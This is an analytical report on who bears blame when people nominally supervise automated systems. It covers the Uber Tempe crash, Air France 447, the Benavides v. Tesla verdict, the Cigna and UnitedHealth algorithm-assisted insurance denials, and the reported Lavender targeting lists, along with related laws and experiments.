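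The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions, including paper scoring charts and AI systems. CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the text. Providers must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when using these tools. They must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and then work to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

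Because the ban concerns how providers use a tool, it could plausibly apply to selective adherence, such as when a clinic's doctors follow a recommendation for further tests for white patients but override it for Black patients. The duty to identify risky tools is narrower, and its wording does not seem to cover a tool that leaves out race but uses a closely linked factor, such as past healthcare spending, although the general ban still applies.

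Rule 92.210 remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, but the list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include 92.210. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the remaining protections, including those on race, age and disability.

How strictly it will do so is less certain. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI, an older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, even unintentionally, and biased AI tools usually cause harm in this way. According to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, HHS made the change without first seeking public comment, and it took effect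 immediately. Its consequences for 92.210 are unclear because that rule rests on a different law, the Affordable Care Act, and has its own duties to identify and reduce risk.

Providers also need to know what goes into a tool before they can tell whether those duties apply. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* (2026) objects to an HHS proposal to remove federal transparency requirements for healthcare AI. If developers no longer had to disclose this information, hospitals would have to get it through their contracts, and a small clinic might lack the bargaining power to insist.

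## Drivers and pilots blamed when automation fails

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have two seconds to act after half an hour in which the car needed no help, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's flag can look at the scan again. Vehicles and aircraft also record what they do, so investigators can often work out what the machine and the person each got wrong.

### What the software saw in Tempe

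On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, was behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

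| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around it |
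| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Software began a one-second pause without emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, still in the path | Alarm sounded and software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as an object that had just appeared, although she had been crossing steadily. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

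Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and Vasquez was supposed to act, but nothing alerted her that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the impact, the car would sound an alarm and slow gently.

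The car was a modified Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

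### What Vasquez and Uber did

Phone records show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds.

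Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the car's system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB's video evidence fits this account poorly, though reading work messages would also have taken her eyes off the road.

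According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. Vasquez looked up about one second before the crash.

The NTSB also found serious failings at Uber. The company's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. It originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Uber had cameras that could show whether drivers were watching the road, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

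Uber therefore knew that some drivers used their phones, and it could have found out how many. After the crash, it went back to two people per car and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against driver complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB makes these findings to prevent accidents and does not assign legal fault, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

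### One person convicted

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked a neighbouring county to decide on charges. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. Polk also doubted that the crash video accurately showed what a driver could have seen, and recommended expert analysis before anyone decided whether to charge Vasquez.

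Prosecutors cleared Uber in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted the report that set out the company's failings in full. They charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020, ten months after the report.

In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation. The defence argued that Uber should share the blame because putting one person in the car made a crash inevitable. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), so no jury divided the fault between the company and its driver.

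### Elish's moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used the Tempe crash as an example before prosecutors charged Vasquez. Elish argues that while a car's crumple zone protects the people inside it, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, and with it the people who designed and managed the system, at the expense of the operator, who takes the blame.

Elish's first main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and a misleading reading convinced the operators that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Their decision made the accident much worse, but it followed from the information they had. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble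 with a clogged pipe. Newspaper headlines nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not those of the control room's designers.

The second is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. Without a reliable speed reading, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling it. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot pulled the nose up when it needed to go down.

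The design made the mistake harder to correct. The two pilots' control sticks did not move together, so neither could feel what the other was doing. At very steep angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

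Elish points out that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand in an emergency. Airbus also knew that ice could block this type of sensor and had begun replacing it, but nobody had replaced the ones on this plane. The official investigation listed problems with training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew, but many news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

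Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the faults, and months of inquiry had traced the overdoses to the machine before the story became public. Elish therefore expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which they visibly did something wrong.

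Elish describes a real pattern in these cases but chose them to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and suggests that these perceptions may influence liability. The later court decisions are a useful test of that suggestion.

The Tempe crash fits the idea of a moral crumple zone fairly well. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) describes how headlines shifted from Uber to the driver within days. Prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez. But she had more control than the word "crumple" implies, because she could have turned off the television show, even though she could not change the software or bring back the second employee.

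### The French courts and flight 447

The pilots of flight 447 died in the crash, so the French criminal case was against Air France and Airbus. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but it later went to trial, and a court acquitted both companies in April 2023. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court's finding that they were "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. Each received the maximum fine of €225,000, a very small sum for companies of their size.

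Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it will appeal its conviction to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which will review the legal questions. The company points out that the conviction went against the public prosecutor's submissions. Air France is appealing too, according to Newsday (2026), and the dispute could last for years.

The conviction is evidence against any claim that operators always end up with the blame. But it supports Elish's analysis of the accident itself, because the court considered the companies' role as well as the pilots' actions in the last four minutes. The conviction also took almost 17 years, and in that time many people will have remembered only the story about confused pilots. "Solely and entirely" may overstate the companies' part in causing the crash, because the crew's responses contributed to it. A court can reasonably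 decide that only the companies deserve punishment while accepting that the pilots made mistakes.

### A jury divides the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

Criminal courts convict or acquit each defendant, but an American civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault. A jury did this after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

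McGee settled with the victims separately. At its trial in 2025, Tesla blamed him for the crash and argued that no driver-assistance system of this kind could have prevented it. Tesla has also said that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and done more to make sure they paid attention. They also criticised the name "Autopilot" for exaggerating what the system could do.

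In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Expert Institute, which supplies expert witnesses to lawyers, breaks down the damages. The jury valued the losses of Benavides' family at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed a third of that:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million

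The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla had the smaller share of the fault but was held liable for about $243 million in total. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

The amount could still change. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. As a fallback, it argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes, which would cut the total to about $170 million, and that the US Constitution limits them to an amount equal to that compensation, which would cut the total to about $85 million. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit,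 where business groups filed a brief in July asking the judges to throw out the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The victims were bystanders, which mattered a great deal. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been drivers, and in most American states, someone who is mainly at fault for their own injury cannot recover damages. If McGee had sued, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in those states. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Drivers may therefore be less likely to act as a crumple zone, taking the blame for the automation, when the injured person is a blameless bystander.

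Settlements may leave few further verdicts to learn from. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), reports that Tesla settled another fatal case in September 2026, shortly before trial. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a fire engine in California, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The terms are secret, so the public doesn't know how much of the blame Tesla accepted in practice.

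### How people blame drivers and cars in experiments

One jury's percentages are weak evidence of how people in general divide blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied that question in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about made-up crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants judged how much each driver was to blame.

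The researchers varied who made the mistake. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver intervened and caused the crash, so only the second was at fault. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both were at fault. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. But when a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

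Tempe and Key Largo both resemble the second kind of story, and the Benavides jury, like the experiment's participants, blamed the driver (67%) more than Tesla (33%). Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their systems, and suggested that national safety rules might work better. The $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla gives some reason to doubt that juries will always be so lenient with manufacturers. The Benavides jurors heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's design choices and public statements, whereas the experiment's participants had only a short description.

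Later experiments seem at first to contradict this result. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du ran four experiments with 1,045 people. Participants judged a crash more harshly and assigned more blame when the automation caused it than when the human driver caused an equivalent one. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) similarly found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even when they recognised that the situation was difficult.

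These later studies mostly compared a machine's mistake with a person's, while Awad's key result concerns crashes in which both failed. People may be hard on a machine that fails alone but easier on it when there is also a careless human to blame. If so, adding a human supervisor could protect a manufacturer's reputation even if the supervisor prevents very few crashes. That would be close to what Elish describes. However, none of these experiments tested it directly, and all of them used imaginary crashes.

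### When it is fair to blame the person watching

The case for blaming safety drivers is that they accept a paid job watching the road, knowing that someone could die if they stop. Vasquez's job required no unusual skill, and she had three weeks of training, which included practice with dummies that stepped into the car's path. Uber's rules also banned phones.

Staying alert is harder when passively watching a machine for long periods than when driving. The NTSB reviewed research on monitoring automation and concluded that people are "very poor at this task". They also get worse as the machine improves, because a system that rarely fails gives them few reasons to stay alert. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had to concentrate for only about an hour, yet they missed many events that their aid failed to announce.

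Suppose a company has 250 careful safety drivers, each of whom is inattentive 5% of the time. If each meets one sudden hazard a year, about 12 will be inattentive when it happens. The company cannot predict which drivers will be unlucky, but it can be almost certain that some will. It is hard to say that those 12 deserve much more blame than the other 238, who were inattentive just as often. The company had far more control over the number of such cases, because it could have added automatic braking or an attention alarm.

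Vasquez did more than let her attention drift. She looked down for about a third of the trip, once for more than 26 seconds. It is fair to blame her for that, even though boredom made it more tempting. But Uber is also to blame, because it relied on a single person to catch the software's mistakes, removed other protections and seldom checked whether that person was watching. Herzberg would probably have survived if the safety driver had been careful, and Uber might have prevented her death despite Vasquez's inattention if it had taken more care itself.

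Bringing back a second employee may help less than Uber and the NTSB hope, because a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's simulator. In Tempe, though, a colleague in the passenger seat would at least have noticed that the driver was watching a television show.

The pilots of flight 447 are harder to blame than Vasquez. They were trying to save the aircraft, and it gave them misleading signals during an emergency they had little practice handling. McGee is somewhere in between. He chose to look for his phone, but he was a customer without a safety driver's training, and the jury heard evidence that Tesla had encouraged too much confidence in the system. In the interview with MIT Technology Review, Elish suggests that regulators should ask whether the role they are giving safety drivers is reasonable. It is best to ask this before a crash, because afterwards the operator's mistake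 is much easier to see than the hundreds of uneventful hours that preceded it.

### A different rule in Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in immediately. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is on, and generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light.

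The user-in-charge keeps several duties. They must be fit and qualified to drive, which rules out being drunk, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance, the vehicle's condition and children's seat belts. They must also take over driving when the vehicle signals them to. The vehicle must give them enough time to respond and deal safely with the situation if they don't. But once that time runs out, they lose their protection and are responsible for the driving again.

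The immunity covers criminal offences, while a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. It requires the insurer to pay the victims when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove which person or line of code failed.

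Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have gained the immunity, because Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both needed someone to keep watching and so would not have counted as self-driving under the Act. The immunity covers people who are allowed to stop watching, so those who must supervise an imperfect system are about as exposed as before. The Act does help them indirectly by restricting marketing that could make drivers think an assistance system can drive itself, which was one of the complaints about Autopilot.

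The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations, and the government has aimed to have it fully working in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the immunity does not yet protect anyone in December 2026. When it does, the hardest cases will probably involve the handover, because a person who has legitimately been reading or watching a film must understand the surrounding traffic and take control before time runs out.

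## Insurance doctors who sign algorithm-assisted denials

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver, the last person who could have stopped the car. A doctor who signs an American health insurer's refusal to pay is similarly the last person who could catch the software's mistake before the patient gets the bill. But patients have sued the insurers instead of the doctors, and the two lawsuits described here depend on whether the doctors actually made the decisions they signed.

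### Why insurers need a doctor's signature

Health insurers generally pay only for "medically necessary" care, which is roughly care that the patient's condition calls for. They may check this before treatment, during a stay in a nursing facility, or once the bill arrives. Software can do part of the checking by comparing each request with a list of rules or with records of earlier patients.

Insurers save money when they refuse claims, so many states require a doctor to review any refusal on medical grounds. These doctors, called medical directors, usually work for the insurer. Regulators told ProPublica in 2023 that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's policy and use their own expertise.

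Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial, usually with a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them, so those patients avoided denials even though no doctor looked at their claims.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If the procedure did not match the diagnosis, the claim went to a medical director, who signed the denial in a batch with others without opening the patient's file. ProPublica investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

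Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent doctor overturned the denial seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had based the decision on the patient's records and still got it wrong, so a slower review by the same company would not necessarily have helped.

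In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Traditional reviews cost a few hundred dollars each, so using them to refuse those claims would have lost money. Cigna added the test. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most mistakes would never be discovered.

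Cigna describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool. The company told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment by automatically approving correctly coded claims for routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" at all.

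A simple list can replace a doctor's judgement as completely as a complex model can, though Cigna may be right that matching codes against a list is too simple to count as AI. A patient who has to pay $350 for one test may skip the next. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led PxDx's development, gave a better defence when he said the list identifies claims Cigna had a right to refuse anyway. A carefully written list would also treat like claims alike, which individual reviewers often fail to do. But it could not recognise an unusual patient who needed the test, and the doctors who might have recognised one did not see the file.

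### Seconds per claim

A simple calculation can show whether reviewers had time to do their job:

time per case = total time spent reviewing ÷ number of cases

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Most people can read about five words in that time. In total, the doctors spent about 100 hours on these denials.

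The conclusion holds without the 1.2-second average. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If that doctor worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, each claim would have received at most 9.5 seconds on average, far too little time to read a medical record. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for two months. Muney acknowledged that individual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

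A very short review time shows that a review was nominal, but a doctor can also keep a file open for ten minutes without thinking about it. A regulator would also need to know how often doctors reject the software's proposed denials. If they never do, the final decisions are exactly as accurate as the list. ProPublica's figures count denials but do not show how many were wrong or how many claims PxDx approved. A regulator could learn more by inserting some claims that the list wrongly rejects and counting how many the doctors catch.

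### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, makes a harder prediction, about how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises their allegations. nH Predict estimates the care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of doctors' judgement, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it.

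Some of the alleged pressure came from targets. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation in which the health news site STAT reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the estimate. If it applied to the average across many patients, they could extend one person's stay only by shortening someone else's.

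UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account, in which nH Predict helps patients and staff plan future care and doctors make every decision to deny coverage. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who review each patient's clinical information.

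In principle, this is a much stronger safeguard than batches of 50. Whether the doctors have enough time depends on how many cases they receive. If every coordinator referred one case a day, each medical director would have about 16, or half an hour for each in an eight-hour day. If every coordinator referred five, the director would have about six minutes for each.

Both sides could also be partly right. A coordinator under pressure to keep to the estimate might refer a patient they would otherwise have approved. A doctor would still make the final decision, but nH Predict would have influenced which patients faced a possible denial.

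The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are overturned. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) disputes the plaintiffs' reversal figures and objects that some seem to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even an accurate figure would not mean that 90% of all denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 45 win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the appeals have shown only 4.5% of all the denials to be wrong, and nobody has tested the other 950.

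The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth approves claims that reach the last stages of appeal so that no case gets a final ruling. If so, some reversals reflect the company's tactics and are weak evidence of whether the original decision was right. A high reversal rate is a good reason to examine a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients are suing companies in both cases. The latest filings, from August and September 2026, show the following position.

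| | Cigna, over PxDx | UnitedHealth, over nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal court in California | Federal court in Minnesota |
| Defendants | The Cigna Group and Cigna Health and Life Insurance Company | UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth |
| Surviving claims | Breach of the duty to run a health plan properly; unfair competition | Breach of contract; breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts |
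| Dismissed claims | Payment of the refused benefits | Five other claims under state law |
| Next steps | Request to sue on behalf of a wider group, with a proposed date of 29 October 2026; trial set for November 2027 | Plaintiffs' expert evidence, due 14 October 2026 |

Neither court had decided whether the allegations were true. In the Cigna case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) considered whether the claims could proceed if the allegations were true. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the company argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, reasoning that the promise did not allow software to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that doctors who spent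 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the software either.

Three of the original six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their bills and they had no evidence that it had. Patients cannot easily challenge a nominal review if they do not know whether their bills received one. By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Another group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut.

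In the UnitedHealth case, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. The two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. The company can keep the source code and data private, so the case may reveal more about pressure on staff than about the model. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because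 UnitedHealth brought in the contractor and its software together, the increase does not show how much the software contributed.

### Have any of the doctors faced a court or a licensing board?

None of the three lawsuits names a reviewing doctor as a defendant. The UnitedHealth complaint lists 50 unidentified defendants, a common way to allow others to be added later, but the company asserts in its answer that they do not exist. Cigna employees have given evidence as witnesses. Neither ProPublica's report nor the court rulings mention a licensing case against a doctor over PxDx or nH Predict, though boards often keep complaints confidential.

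Licensing boards may have the power to act against insurance doctors who sign algorithm-assisted denials. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court let the state medical board pursue an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation, because the refusal was a medical decision. That case did not involve an algorithm. Patients would generally find it harder to sue an insurer's doctor for malpractice than the doctor who treated them, because the insurer's doctor often has no doctor-patient relationship with them.

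Insurers' doctors have therefore not become a moral crumple zone so far. That seems mostly fair, since the insurer chose the software and set the pace of work. But a doctor who signs 60,000 denials in a month knows they have not read the files, and so bears more responsibility than an operator misled by a machine.

### Laws that reserve denials for a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make those decisions after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software insurers use in these reviews may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

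Several states have since passed similar laws.

| Law | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make a denial, "wholly or partly"; the state can audit its use |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or change care; insurers must report whether they used it in denials |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the only basis for a denial on medical grounds |
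| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually, using independent judgement |

The history of Cigna's PxDx system suggests that requiring a doctor to decide denials mainly produces a doctor's signature. California already allowed only licensed professionals to make medical denials before SB 1120, and Judge Drozd applied that older rule to Cigna. Even so, PxDx had been running for more than a decade when ProPublica reported on it, and Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

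The newer laws could do more where they specify what the doctor must do. Arizona's rule most directly targets batch signing, because a doctor cannot review 50 denials individually in ten seconds. Nebraska's is easier to satisfy on paper, since an insurer could argue that the doctor's approval was a second basis for the denial. Texas's law has the strictest wording, but its effect depends on whether sending a doctor a ready-made denial counts as partly making the decision. None of these laws sets a minimum time per case.

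State laws also leave out many patients. They largely do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, as the UnitedHealth ruling shows, and federal law generally keeps states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

Where the laws do apply, genuine review might lead doctors to catch mistakes and insurers to stop refusing claims that cost more to review than to pay. The second effect depends on how thorough the review must be. If a doctor costs $180 an hour, a five-minute review costs $15, and Cigna would still have saved money by refusing the $135 nerve tests. If a full review cost several hundred dollars, paying for the test would have been cheaper.

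There is little evidence yet on whether the new laws have reduced wrongful denials. States could start by collecting the number of denials each doctor signs, the hours spent on them and the share of proposed denials that doctors reject. Cigna already had much of the data on denials per doctor, because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

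## Officers who approve AI-generated targets

In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person they approved for bombing. Cigna's doctors spent even less time on each insurance denial, but patients can appeal a wrongful denial, while the officers were approving killings that could not be undone.

### What officers reportedly checked

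*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a program that searched data on people in Gaza for suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune (2024), and listed up to 37,000 people as suspects. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

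Abraham also discusses a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, explains how to build a similar "target machine". Its examples of useful clues include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Such clues can be informative in bulk, but civilians who flee bombing also change addresses.

One officer told Abraham that the number of suspects kept changing because the cutoff depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. With a broad definition, the system also picked out police officers and civil defence workers.

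Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why the system had chosen someone or examine the intelligence behind the choice. Officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and that some of the people wrongly listed had little or no connection to a militant group.

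The remaining check was whether the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's name suggested the system had made a mistake. Common Dreams quotes an officer identified as B., who told +972 that a person had to verify each target "for just a few seconds". Another officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it wrongly. The true number could be higher or lower, because a sample checked at one cutoff does not show how accurate the list was at another. One officer would need about 206 hours to check everyone for 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

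Checking for women may catch very few of the errors. Suppose Lavender lists 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. The officer rejects the five women and approves the other 995 people, including 95 who were wrongly listed. All of the officer's overrides are correct, but the list's accuracy rises only from 90% to 90.5%.

A mistake could also kill the target's family and neighbours. The officers told +972 that the army often bombed suspects at home. The Independent's *Israel reportedly used ‘Lavender’ AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets* reports their claim that planners would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one low-level operative.

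### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejected much of this in its response to the Guardian, which had also received the officers' accounts. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually and does not attack when that harm would be excessive.

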